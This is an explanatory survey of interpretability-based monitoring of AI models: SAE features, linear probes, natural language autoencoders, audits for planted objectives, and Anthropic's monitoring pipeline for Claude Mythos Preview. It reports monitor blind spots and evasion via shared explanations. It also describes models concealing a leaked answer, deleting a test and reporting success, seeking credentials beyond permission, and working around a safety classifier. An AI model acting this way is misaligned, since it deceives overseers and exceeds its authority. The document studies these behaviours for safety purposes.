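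Each feature contributes $f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$ to the score, so even a very strong feature contributes nothing if its direction is at right angles to the probe's. A weak feature can contribute a lot if its direction is well aligned with the probe's.

The earlier example of reconstruction error is an extreme case. The activation was (3.2, 3.85), the only active feature had the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 5, and the error was (0.2, −0.15). A probe with weights of 0.8 and −0.6 and no constant gives a score of 0.25. The feature contributes 5 × (0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 0, and the error contributes 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.25. A reviewer who looked up the active feature would read the label of a feature that had no effect on the alarm, which came entirely from the unlabeled error.

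A two-stage monitor could avoid this by listing the products instead of the strengths, along with the part of the score that comes from the reconstruction error. For a linear probe, the sum is exact at each token and also when the probe averages its scores over tokens. The reviewer would at least know when the features account for only a small part of the score. This requires only the probe's weights and the dictionary, with no new training.

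Lists of active features also miss features that a jailbreak has switched off. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) examines the 25 top-ranked features that its method uses to counteract jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B. All 25 were weaker when a jailbreak was added to the harmful request, and only six were active on any of the jailbroken training samples. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features rather than by introducing new ones. A list of active features for one of these jailbroken prompts would omit at least 19 of the 25. Reading the labels of those features would not always help either, since the second-ranked one had no discernible pattern.

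### Scores that add up labelled features

The mismatch between probe and explanation disappears if the features themselves produce the score. Dugan and colleagues use this approach in their detector for AI-written text. When they keep only features whose labels predict their activity with a correlation of at least 0.7, every part of the score except the constant comes from a feature with a tested label. Their tests of the explanations would also work for a misuse classifier, although AI-written text is not a safety problem of the kind discussed so far.

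Discarding the badly labelled features can lower recall a lot, depending on the dictionary. With the published Gemma Scope dictionaries, recall at a 5% false-positive rate fell by between 8 and 21 percentage points across four test sets. With dictionaries finetuned on text from the task, recall fell from 86.8% to 81.4% on familiar data but changed by about one point or less on the three unfamiliar sets. Finetuning the dictionary therefore seems more useful to someone who wants readable inputs than to someone who only wants detection.

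An exact sum can still mislead readers if the labels are wrong, so the team tested whether changing a text in the way a label suggests changes its score as expected. They used 500 human-written and 500 AI-written documents from each of two collections. For each feature that contributed to a document's score, they gave a Gemini model the feature's label and had it rewrite the document to remove only what the label described. If the label is accurate, the score should change by about the feature's contribution.

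On academic peer reviews, features with larger contributions tended to have larger effects when the model rewrote the text to remove them, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.81. The effect was in the expected direction for 89% to 99% of features. On a more varied collection of texts, the correlations were only 0.36 to 0.62, and the effect was in the expected direction for 60% to 81% of features, compared with 50% for guessing. Keeping only well-labelled features improved the correlations. Some of the mismatch comes from the rewriting, which also changed features it was supposed to leave alone.

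The team also tested whether the lists of features were reasonably complete. It asked Gemini to rewrite 2,500 AI-written documents from each collection so that they would pass as human. A plain request changed at most 8.7% of the detector's verdicts. The team then listed the active features and their importance in the prompt, and repeated this three times with updated lists. This changed 60% to 100% of the verdicts. If the lists had left out most of what the detector uses, removing the listed features should have had less effect.

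This is good evidence for the explanations, but it also shows that sharing them is risky. A user whose message is blocked could use the list of reasons to get the next one through. A company could show the list only to its reviewers, but then the user would have to contest the decision without seeing the same evidence.

### A monitor for tool calls

Some developers accept a weaker detector for the sake of readable features. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe a monitor built at the bank Barclays for AI agents, which can call external tools to look up data, send messages or run code. Before each step, the monitor predicts whether the agent needs a tool and whether the next tool call carries low, medium or high risk. Probes on raw activations were more accurate at both tasks:

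| Model and task | Accuracy, raw activations | Accuracy, SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, tool needed | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, tool needed | 81.0% | 71.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, level of risk | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, level of risk | 96.3% | 88.5% |

The accuracy for risk looks high because most tool calls are low-risk. Labelling every call low-risk would be correct for about 89% of the GPT-OSS test cases and 87% of the Gemma ones, and the feature classifiers barely improve on that. On GPT-OSS, they detected 49 of 69 high-risk calls (71%), while the raw probe detected 64 of 83 (77%). Results were more mixed on a different benchmark, where features predicted GPT-OSS's need for a tool better than raw activations did, but raw activations did better in the other three comparisons.

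Part of the gap may arise because the monitor averages the activations of the last 32 tokens and then runs the SAE on the average. SAEs learn from the activations of single tokens, so an average of 32 may be unlike anything in their training data. This could also make the feature labels less reliable, because they describe what activates a feature on single tokens.

Tatsat and Shater keep the SAE version because an auditor can inspect its features, which is a reasonable trade-off if the features are informative. The top features for detecting the need to call a tool have labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language" on GPT-OSS, and "punctuation, numbers, list sequences" on Gemma. An auditor who wants to know why an agent failed to look up a balance sheet learns little from these labels, except perhaps that the monitor relies on how many numbers the text contains.

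The feature labels for risk make more sense. On Gemma, the top five features all concern passwords, accounts or authentication. But the researchers had assigned risk levels using keywords in the tools' names, and the high-risk group includes tools for registering users and changing passwords, so the classifier may have learned only the keyword rule. A reviewer should be able to notice this from the labels, which is a benefit, but the labels don't show that the monitor recognises risk more generally.

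A short list of top features may also leave out most of what drove the score. Tatsat and Shater set the highest-ranked features to zero on ten test steps for each model and recalculated the prediction. On GPT-OSS, removing the top ten features reversed four of the ten decisions and changed the predicted probability by 0.43 on average. On Gemma, removing the top 200 reversed only one decision and changed the probability by 0.15. Gemma's classifier uses 2,000 features, so the top five or ten can't explain much of its score. Ten steps are too few for precise figures, but the difference between the models is large.

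Tatsat and Shater point out that these tests concern the monitor's prediction, not the agent's behaviour. A feature for passwords could raise the monitor's risk estimate even if the agent didn't use that information when it chose a tool. To test whether the agent used it, researchers would have to change the feature while the agent is running.

### Logical rules over features

Another way to make a classifier readable is to replace the weighted sum with a rule. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, which they later renamed ConceptGuard, trained a small SAE on the first attention layer of Llama-3.2-1B. Of its 8,192 features, 473 were active often enough to be useful. The researchers used statistics about each feature's most activating words, along with labels from GPT-4.1, to separate 339 features for boilerplate and punctuation from 134 with a recognisable subject. Their rules then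 count how many of the 134 exceed a threshold:

| Rule for blocking a prompt | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any feature is above its threshold | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least 8 features are, anywhere in the prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least 8 features are, on the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| All 134 features are | 0% | 0% |

The rule with the best balance would block more than a fifth of harmless prompts, so it isn't usable as a safeguard by itself. Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe content, caught only 39.2% of the harmful prompts but blocked none of the harmless ones. These figures don't show which detector is better, because the two have different false-positive rates. The study also doesn't describe any separate validation data for choosing the thresholds and counts, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

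The readability is also limited. The rule "block if eight features are active on one token" is easy to follow, but all 134 features were strongly active on several categories of harm, and 131 were active on "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". A reviewer would know which word caused the block but probably not which kind of harm the system had detected. Part of the reason may be that Aswal and Hudelot trained the SAE on just 1,500 prompts, all harmful, so its training didn't require it to represent the difference between harmful and harmless text. A larger dictionary trained on ordinary text might do better with the same rules.

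### Finding faults in training data

The best-supported use of readable features is to explain what a classifier has learned in general. Looking up the features with the largest weights, or those that differ most between classes, can reveal misleading cues in the training data before anyone deploys the classifier.

Bricken and colleagues discovered the academic-formatting cue in their bioweapon classifiers this way. They noticed a feature with a large negative weight that was active on requests for things like a word count and italic headers. In three of the synthetic datasets, it was active on 10% to 15% of prompts, and a strong majority of those were harmless.

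To see how much the classifier relied on this cue, the team retrained it without the feature. Performance fell on most of the synthetic datasets but stayed about the same on the human-written prompts, which suggests that the cue was a quirk of the synthetic data. The attacks the team built from this feature also fooled the classifier that used raw activations, so looking at features had revealed a weakness in a classifier that didn't use them.

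The DeepMind team had a similar experience before comparing features and probes. One of the features that best separated its harmful requests from its harmless ones responded to question marks. Smith and colleagues then realised that the harmless dataset contained questions, while all the harmful requests were instructions. A classifier trained on that data could have learned to treat a question as safe. The team isn't sure it would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

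Features can also expose wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. As Smith and colleagues describe the result, a single SAE feature predicted grammaticality about as accurately as the dataset's labels did, because so many of the labels were wrong. Scoring the feature only against those labels would have counted its correct answers as errors wherever the label was wrong.

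But Kantamneni and colleagues also showed that linear probes can reveal such faults. They ran a trained probe over a large collection of ordinary text and read the highest-scoring passages, which gave similar results to inspecting features. With the DeepMind data, for example, a probe that had learned to detect questions would probably have given its most extreme scores to passages full of questions. This method takes more interpretation than reading a label, because a person has to work out what the passages have in common. However, it doesn't require an SAE, and it examines the probe the company will actually use.

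SAE features separate the cues, so a reviewer can consider question marks and violent language individually, while a probe's top passages may mix them. The features can also come from a different model than the classifier uses, because the fault is in the data. Smith and colleagues suggest using a small model that already has SAEs to check a dataset before training a classifier on a larger one.

A feature that looks suspicious may still be a legitimate cue. All the classifiers that Dugan and colleagues trained on peer reviews had nearly perfect scores, even one that used only simple linguistic features, so the team suspected that the data were too easy. One of the most important features, active on double colons after bold section headings, occurred in 11 human-written reviews and more than 54,000 written by GPT-4o. If language models do write reviews this way, the cue is legitimate, but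 it may stop working with a new model or a small change to the prompt. The features let a person see such a cue, but the person must still judge whether to rely on it.

### Studies of human reviewers

Companies would use these explanations to help people make decisions, so the natural test is whether reviewers become faster or more accurate with them. Few published studies seem to have measured this, and the closest ones test something else.

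*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces SAEfarer, a tool for examining a classifier through its features. It shows, for example, how often the classifier makes mistakes on texts that activate each feature. The researchers asked five PhD students to try the tool to learn how usable it was and how to improve it. All five worked on interpretability and already knew about SAEs, so their experience may be very different from a content moderator's.

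*C²R* (2026) proposes a way to reduce feature splitting and absorption. In the study, three people used the labels of 30 features to predict where those features would be active. Their 1,350 predictions matched a language model's 97.3% of the time. This supports using language models to score labels, but the participants did not judge whether messages were harmful.

A suitable experiment would show groups of reviewers the same flagged messages with different information. One group would see only the text, another would also see the classifier's score, and a third would see the features that contributed to the score. A fourth group could see plausible labels from features that had no effect on the score, to test whether any explanation makes people more confident. The messages would need to include many false alarms, because a reviewer who sees "dangerous pathogens" next to a harmless question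 may become more likely to agree with a mistaken flag.

Better evidence comes from AI agents acting as investigators. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find out what was wrong with a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave. The agents could talk to the model, and some could also use an SAE or search the training data. Adding an SAE did not reliably improve the agents' success rate, whichever other tools they had. The agents found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the motive behind them, which was to exploit known errors in the system that rewards a model during training. Natural language autoencoders, a newer method that explains activations in sentences, helped more.

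### Explanations written in sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the SAE's list of features with a short text. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a single activation $h$ and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the following error small:

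$$\lVert h - \text{reconstructor}(\text{verbalizer}(h)) \rVert^2$$

A copied model can't read an activation at first, so the researchers begin by training both parts on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. The descriptions then account for 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raises this to 60–80%.

As with SAEs, one of the most convincing successes of NLAs was finding a fault in training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before anything in the message plausibly suggested it. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and later found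 such examples.

In another case, the team gave the model an arithmetic problem and a rigged tool that returned 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had already calculated 491 before calling the tool. They referred to deception only when the model answered, so the team thinks it noticed the conflict rather than planned to deceive. A separate analysis with SAE features also showed that the model had calculated the answer in advance. The team got a possible explanation quickly from the NLA and used the features to help check it.

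In the test with the deliberately trained model, agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to any training data, which agents with an SAE couldn't reliably do. When all the training data was available, they also did better than agents without an NLA. The NLA had some advantages in this comparison. It started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it may have inherited knowledge of the motive. The team had also extended the grading rules to accept evidence from a model's internals, after finding that the original rules gave reports based on such evidence too little credit. An NLA trained on a later layer didn't mention the motive.

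### False details in fluent text

Anyone can check whether an SAE feature is active, even if its label is bad, but an NLA's description can contain made-up details. In one example, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description falsely stated that it mentioned a specific source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims are common, but that claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true.

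The researchers derived these rules of thumb from claims about the text, which they could check by reading it. A reviewer would want an NLA for claims about what the model was thinking, which are harder to check. For example, the transcript may not show whether a description that the model "is trying to mislead the user" is true.

A low reconstruction error isn't enough to make a description trustworthy. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. If the verbalizer always wrote "a story about sailing" for activations about viruses, and only for those, the reconstructor could learn this code and rebuild the activations perfectly.

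Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the information doesn't depend on the exact wording. This rules out many codes but not the one in the sailing example, since a French sentence about sailing would work just as well. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which is more reassuring, although the effect was too noisy to check individual claims.

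Researchers have already reduced the problem somewhat. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage of training in which a language model rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead changed the main objective to train the verbalizer on how well a description captures the whole range of activations that could fit it, rather than only a single best guess. On three families of open models, this limited the growth of false claims during training while keeping the gains in useful information.

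*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes judging each claim in a description separately instead of trusting the whole description because it reconstructs the activation well. This seems like the right standard for reviewing flagged cases, where a single false sentence about a user's intentions could decide the outcome. Even a claim that passes may describe only what the activation contains, not how the model used it.

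That difference showed up when Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs can explain a model's mistakes. They prompted Qwen3-8B with 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether the model's answer changed. A language model then judged from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused the mistake. Performance on this task levelled off early in training, and none of their improvements to the method helped much. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

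NLAs may be more useful for showing information that is in a model's activations but not in its output. Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's native language, a book's period and a blogger's age more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the texts. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the texts, was much more accurate than Qwen. A capable reviewer, human or AI, might therefore gain less from the descriptions. A test of the descriptions' value should include a reviewer who sees only the transcript.

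The computation NLAs require also limits how companies can use them. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 300-token message means generating about 150,000 tokens. Averaging activations over a passage reduces the number of descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging also helped reveal fabricated information spread over many tokens, but made a secret word harder to find because the relevant signal was concentrated at the start of the model's reply.

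It would be more practical to run an NLA only on cases that a low-compute probe has flagged, as InterpGuard does with SAE features. But an NLA can't show which part of the activation led to a sentence, so its description is harder to connect to the probe's score. One test would be to delete a claim from the description, rebuild the activation from the remaining text, and check whether the probe's score falls. The result would be only as reliable as the reconstruction, which misses 20% to 40% of the variation.

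## Monitoring frontier models with features when labelled examples are scarce

A linear probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect. AI companies can write thousands of prompts about biological weapons, but they can't easily collect examples of a new model misbehaving in a way nobody has seen before. An SAE learns its features without labels, so a company can search those features for signs of misbehaviour before it has any confirmed cases. Anthropic did this in 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview.

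### Known and unknown concepts

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) divides the uses of SAEs into detection, where the concept is an input, and discovery, where it is an output. Checking whether a text mentions dogs is detection. Finding which concepts in a headline predict how many people click on it is discovery. The concepts found can be familiar ones, such as surprise, which a researcher may not have known predicts clicks.

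The disappointing results for SAEs, including those on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, concern concepts named in advance. Peng and colleagues accept these results but think SAEs have an advantage when the concepts aren't known in advance, because SAEs can produce a list of candidate concepts and probes can't.

Their main evidence comes from a method that Movva and others developed for finding hypotheses in text. It trains an SAE on embeddings, picks out the features that predict an outcome such as clicks, and has a language model label them. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or a prompted language model, and people rated its hypotheses more helpful. A similar search of the human judgments used to train AI assistants found that people often preferred toxic responses.

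Unreliable features cause fewer problems in discovery than in detection. If a feature misses half of the cases that fit its label, a detector built on it misses them too. In discovery, the feature only has to be active often enough for a researcher to notice it. The researcher can then label texts for the concept, check whether the pattern holds, and stop using the feature. A company could also train a linear probe on the labelled texts and use it for routine monitoring.

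The comparisons with probes gave both methods the same labels, so they didn't test whether a dictionary can help someone find a concept they hadn't thought to label. That claim needs its own evidence, and the evidence on headlines may not carry over to misbehaving models. A suitable test would compare searching through features with other ways of finding unexpected concepts, such as asking a language model to read the transcripts and group the strange ones. The search also depends on the dictionary having a feature for the concept, and it is most likely to lack features for rare concepts.

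Peng and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the most important problems may involve known concepts. This seems largely right for misuse, since companies know they want to block help with biological weapons. The argument for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts is stronger for a model's own behaviour, where developers may not know what to expect.

### An early sign of emergent misalignment

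Training a model on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's 2025 study of GPT-4o, is a good example of discovery because the researchers didn't have to guess in advance what such training changes inside the model. They compared how active each feature was before and after the training, selected those that had become much more active, and steered the model with each one to see which affected its behaviour.

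The most influential was the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. This suggests that the bad examples had taught the model to act like a certain type of character, which is a more specific explanation than a probe's score could give.

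When the team trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples, the feature became more active with as little as 5% incorrect data, although the main behavioural test still found no misalignment at that level. A developer who tracked the feature might therefore notice a problem in the training data before it affected the model's answers.

However, the researchers found the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned. A different fault in training could activate some other feature, or none. To use the feature as an alarm, a developer would also need to know how much its activity varies between harmless training runs, because a rise that precedes misalignment in one experiment could also be common in harmless runs.

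### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test discovery more directly by planting a problem in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system, then gave it to four teams of investigators.

Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all of them found the objective. Their methods included SAE features, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and it did not find the objective. This result is encouraging for audits with full access, but it is little evidence of how much SAEs helped, because the fourth team also lacked the training data.

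Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, in which AI agents had the same other tools with and without an SAE. The SAE did not reliably help. So SAE features can supply useful clues about a hidden objective, but there is no good evidence yet that they help investigators find more objectives.

### The monitoring pipeline for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 7, 2026) describes using features to monitor a frontier model during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. A model can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward.

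The team trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. It then chose features for concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the task as intended). To find these features, the team used an automated system to write pairs of texts that differed in the concept. For example, one text might describe an employee admitting a mistake, and the other the same employee hiding it. A feature active only on the second text is a candidate for deception. The team also added features it had noticed while investigating individual transcripts.

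The team periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's maximum strength in each transcript. It flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, a collection of transcripts used as a baseline. Claude models then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The team discarded clusters where a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a dishonest character. It filtered the rest for concerning behaviour, and people read the worst cases.

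The later steps are necessary because a percentile threshold always flags something. Suppose the monitor uses 20 features that vary independently. Even if the new transcripts are exactly like the calibration set, the share with at least one flag is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

The figure would be lower if the features tend to be active together. In either case, the threshold mostly determines how much material goes to the next step, and the number of flags is a poor measure of how often the model misbehaves. Long transcripts are also more likely to be flagged, as with other uses of maximum pooling.

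The pipeline is only partly an example of discovery as Peng and colleagues define it. Most of the concepts were on a list before the search began, and the team could have built a simple probe for each from the same pairs of texts. But nobody could specify in advance how a concept like deception would appear in real training tasks. The features the team added after seeing them in transcripts are closer to discovery.

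Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that the pipeline had revealed, but never used the features themselves as a training signal. This precaution makes sense because rewarding a model for keeping a "deception" feature inactive could teach it to represent deception differently, so that it still deceived people but the feature no longer detected it.

### What features added to the written record

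In one flagged episode, the model had to complete a task in a web browser and concluded that its tools weren't sufficient. It looked for a way to run shell commands and eventually ran them through the computer's application finder. Features for "security bypass" and "snooping and stealthy investigation" were active as it did so. Anyone who read the transcript could have seen the workaround. The features helped by picking this transcript out of a large sample, though a language model that read every transcript might also have found it.

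The features added more in another episode, where the model had to make a code change that involved deleting files. Because of a bug, it had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. This solved the task, and a grader that checked only the result would have accepted it. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered the plan. Anthropic worried that rewarding such a solution could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as moral, and that this habit could spread to other situations. The weight this concern deserves depends on whether the label is right, since the action itself was fairly innocent.

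Two cases from Anthropic's internal use of early versions of the model were more serious, because the model tried to hide what it had done. In one, it had been told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task, but it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted this answer without disclosing the leak. It also widened its confidence interval to make the result look less suspicious, writing that the interval should be "tight but not implausibly tight".

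The written reasoning was incriminating enough in this case, but the features helped to establish the order of events. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, and features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. Anthropic concluded that the search was a genuine accident and that the dishonesty came afterwards. The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first, because the dictionary could simply lack a feature for deliberately careless searches. (Anthropic did not observe this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model.)

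### Checks against other tools

The team checked what the features suggested against descriptions from a natural language autoencoder's verbalizer, and could also steer the model to test whether a feature affected its behaviour. Both checks were useful when the model tried to fix a bug and submit signed code without the necessary credentials. After a user objected, "But you did it before!", the model searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program.

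A feature for security risks and data leaks activated when the search began and grew stronger during the attempt to read memory. The verbalizer's descriptions also mentioned extracting secrets. Anthropic concluded that the model represented its actions as risky, but found no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong. Steering with a related feature for unsafe code made the model search for credentials much less often, so the feature's direction could influence the behaviour. However, misconduct did not simply increase with the feature's strength, which makes features for "transgressive actions" hard to interpret.

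The two tools can also suggest different readings of the same event. In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from adding a setting that would have disabled permission checks. The model agreed with the block, then planned to leave the setting out of the script and tell the user to add it later. Features for secrecy, evasion and policy violations were active, and a reviewer who saw only those labels could easily have concluded that the model was being deliberately deceptive. But the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model saw its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic considers the two findings compatible if the features reflected only that the model was getting around a check.

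In one case, the features seem to have missed the model's awareness of a grader. The model was told to fix five failing tests without modifying test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, including worries about a penalty for deleting tests, although the model's text never mentioned grading. SAE features for rule-breaking were active, but the team found none for awareness of a grader.

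Anthropic trusted the verbalizer here because its descriptions mentioned the grader so often, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature. That is plausible, but the verbalizer can produce false descriptions, and the task's instructions did mention rewards. Anthropic also didn't test whether the model's representations of a grader affected its behavior. Agreement between an SAE and a verbalizer is some evidence of what an activation contains, but both tools read the same activations, and neither shows by itself what caused an action.

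When the team tried to explain why certain bad behaviours had become more common during post-training, it struggled to trace the change to particular features, partly because the features' effects on behaviour also changed during training. A much simpler method, searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the bad behaviour, identified some of the examples responsible.

### From features to a mix of tools

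Even in April, SAE features were only one of several tools for monitoring. Anthropic used the activation verbalizer and a probe derived from pairs of prompts to measure whether the model recognised that it was being tested. In tests that didn't openly mention evaluation, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of this awareness, and the model didn't express it in most of those cases. The rate was about 0.3% in ordinary internal use. The percentages depend mainly on the verbalizer, because the probe was noisy and agreed with it only weakly.

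Later system cards continued this work under broader names. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that such actions were transgressive. Anthropic also introduced more detailed measurements of whether the model thinks about being tested or graded. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 placed its analyses of model internals in the section on the alignment assessment's reliability. These analyses therefore also served as a check on Anthropic's other tests, which are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

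By November, Anthropic had turned this check into a score. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the two models, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the method from their system card. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence links the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level on 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

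This 43% can't be compared with the 7.6% from April, since one figure counts whole transcripts and the other counts turns. cheema also objects that the score doesn't show how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The April team did test for an effect on behaviour, by suppressing directions associated with being tested or monitored. This made an early version of Mythos Preview moderately more likely to misbehave, mainly by cooperating with misuse. The team found those directions using contrasting prompts, not SAE features.

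The quoted method combines "interpretability tools" without ranking them, so the November score can't be credited to SAE features, probes or verbalizers individually. By April, sentence-writing tools had taken over some of the work of interpreting transcripts, but Anthropic hasn't abandoned SAEs. In June, its *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool and presented preliminary work on "turn-averaged" SAEs. As the name suggests, these summarise a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token, which could suit the review of long transcripts.

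The purpose of this research has also changed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components, the project that SAEs came from. As of December 3, the team gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include catching misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

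Lindsey's practical reason for the urgency is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This strengthens the case for monitoring activations, but not for any particular method, since probes, SAEs and verbalizers can all find things that the model didn't write down.

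### Why flagged cases give no estimate of recall

The pipeline for Mythos Preview produced real cases that people could investigate, which may be enough for improving a training process. A company that wants to rely on the monitor to catch misbehaviour also needs to know its recall.

Reviewers read only the transcripts a monitor flags, so they know how many cases of misbehaviour it found but not how many it missed. Suppose a monitor examines a million transcripts and flags 10,000, and reviewers confirm 200 cases. Its recall is 80% if the other 990,000 transcripts contain 50 more cases, but 10% if they contain 1,800.

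Checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts would help, but the sample has to be large because misbehaviour is rare. If reviewers read 1,000 of them and find no misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. There could then be almost 3,000 missed cases, and recall could be as low as about 6%. To show with the same confidence that recall is at least 50%, they would have to read about 15,000 unflagged transcripts and find none.

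The same problem affects published rates of misbehaviour. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission systems or safety classifiers, or launched other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure includes only cases the monitoring caught, so the true rate could be higher.

A second monitor can give a rough estimate of the first monitor's recall without all that reading. If the second monitor finds 100 confirmed cases and 50 of them are among the first monitor's 200, the first has caught half of the second's cases, so its recall might be about 50%. But this assumes that the two monitors miss cases independently. SAE features and a verbalizer use the same activations, so they may well miss the same subtle cases, which would make the estimate too high.

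Reading more transcripts also can't show what the monitor missed if the misbehaviour leaves no trace in the text. If a model conceals its reasons and its actions look ordinary, a person who reads an unflagged transcript will probably judge it harmless and count the miss as a correct decision. Planted objectives avoid this problem because the researchers know in advance what they planted. They could train many models with different hidden behaviours, run the monitor on them without telling its operators which are which, and count how many it catches. This would measure recall for planted behaviours, which may be easier or harder to detect than ones that arise by accident in training.

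## Safety features that do not track the behaviour they are named for

Anthropic chose features for monitoring Claude Mythos Preview because they seemed to represent concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. A feature can be accurately named and still be a poor warning sign, because it may activate for reasons that have little to do with the model's behaviour.

### Mentioning, representing and causing deception

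One could make three claims about a feature labelled "deception". The weakest is that it is active when a text mentions deception, no matter who is deceiving whom. A stronger claim is that it is active when the model represents that it is itself deceiving someone. The third is that the feature helps cause the deception, so that changing its strength changes whether the model lies.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a novel about a man who sells forged paintings. The feature is active throughout the summary, so the first claim holds. But the model is describing the plot honestly, so the feature is neither tracking nor causing deception by the model. Suppressing the feature might make the summary vaguer about the forgeries, but it couldn't make it more honest.

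An AI agent that hasn't run any tests might report, "All the tests passed." That sentence doesn't mention deception, so a feature that tracks only mentions of deception could be inactive during a lie that a monitor should catch.

Testing the second claim requires pairs of cases with nearly the same topic and wording, where the model lies in one and tells the truth in the other. Testing the third requires changing the feature's strength while the model runs. Most label tests check only whether a label predicts which texts activate the feature, so a feature that merely tracks mentions of lying can pass them. The third claim need not be true for monitoring, since a feature that is reliably active during lies is a useful alarm even if it does not influence them.

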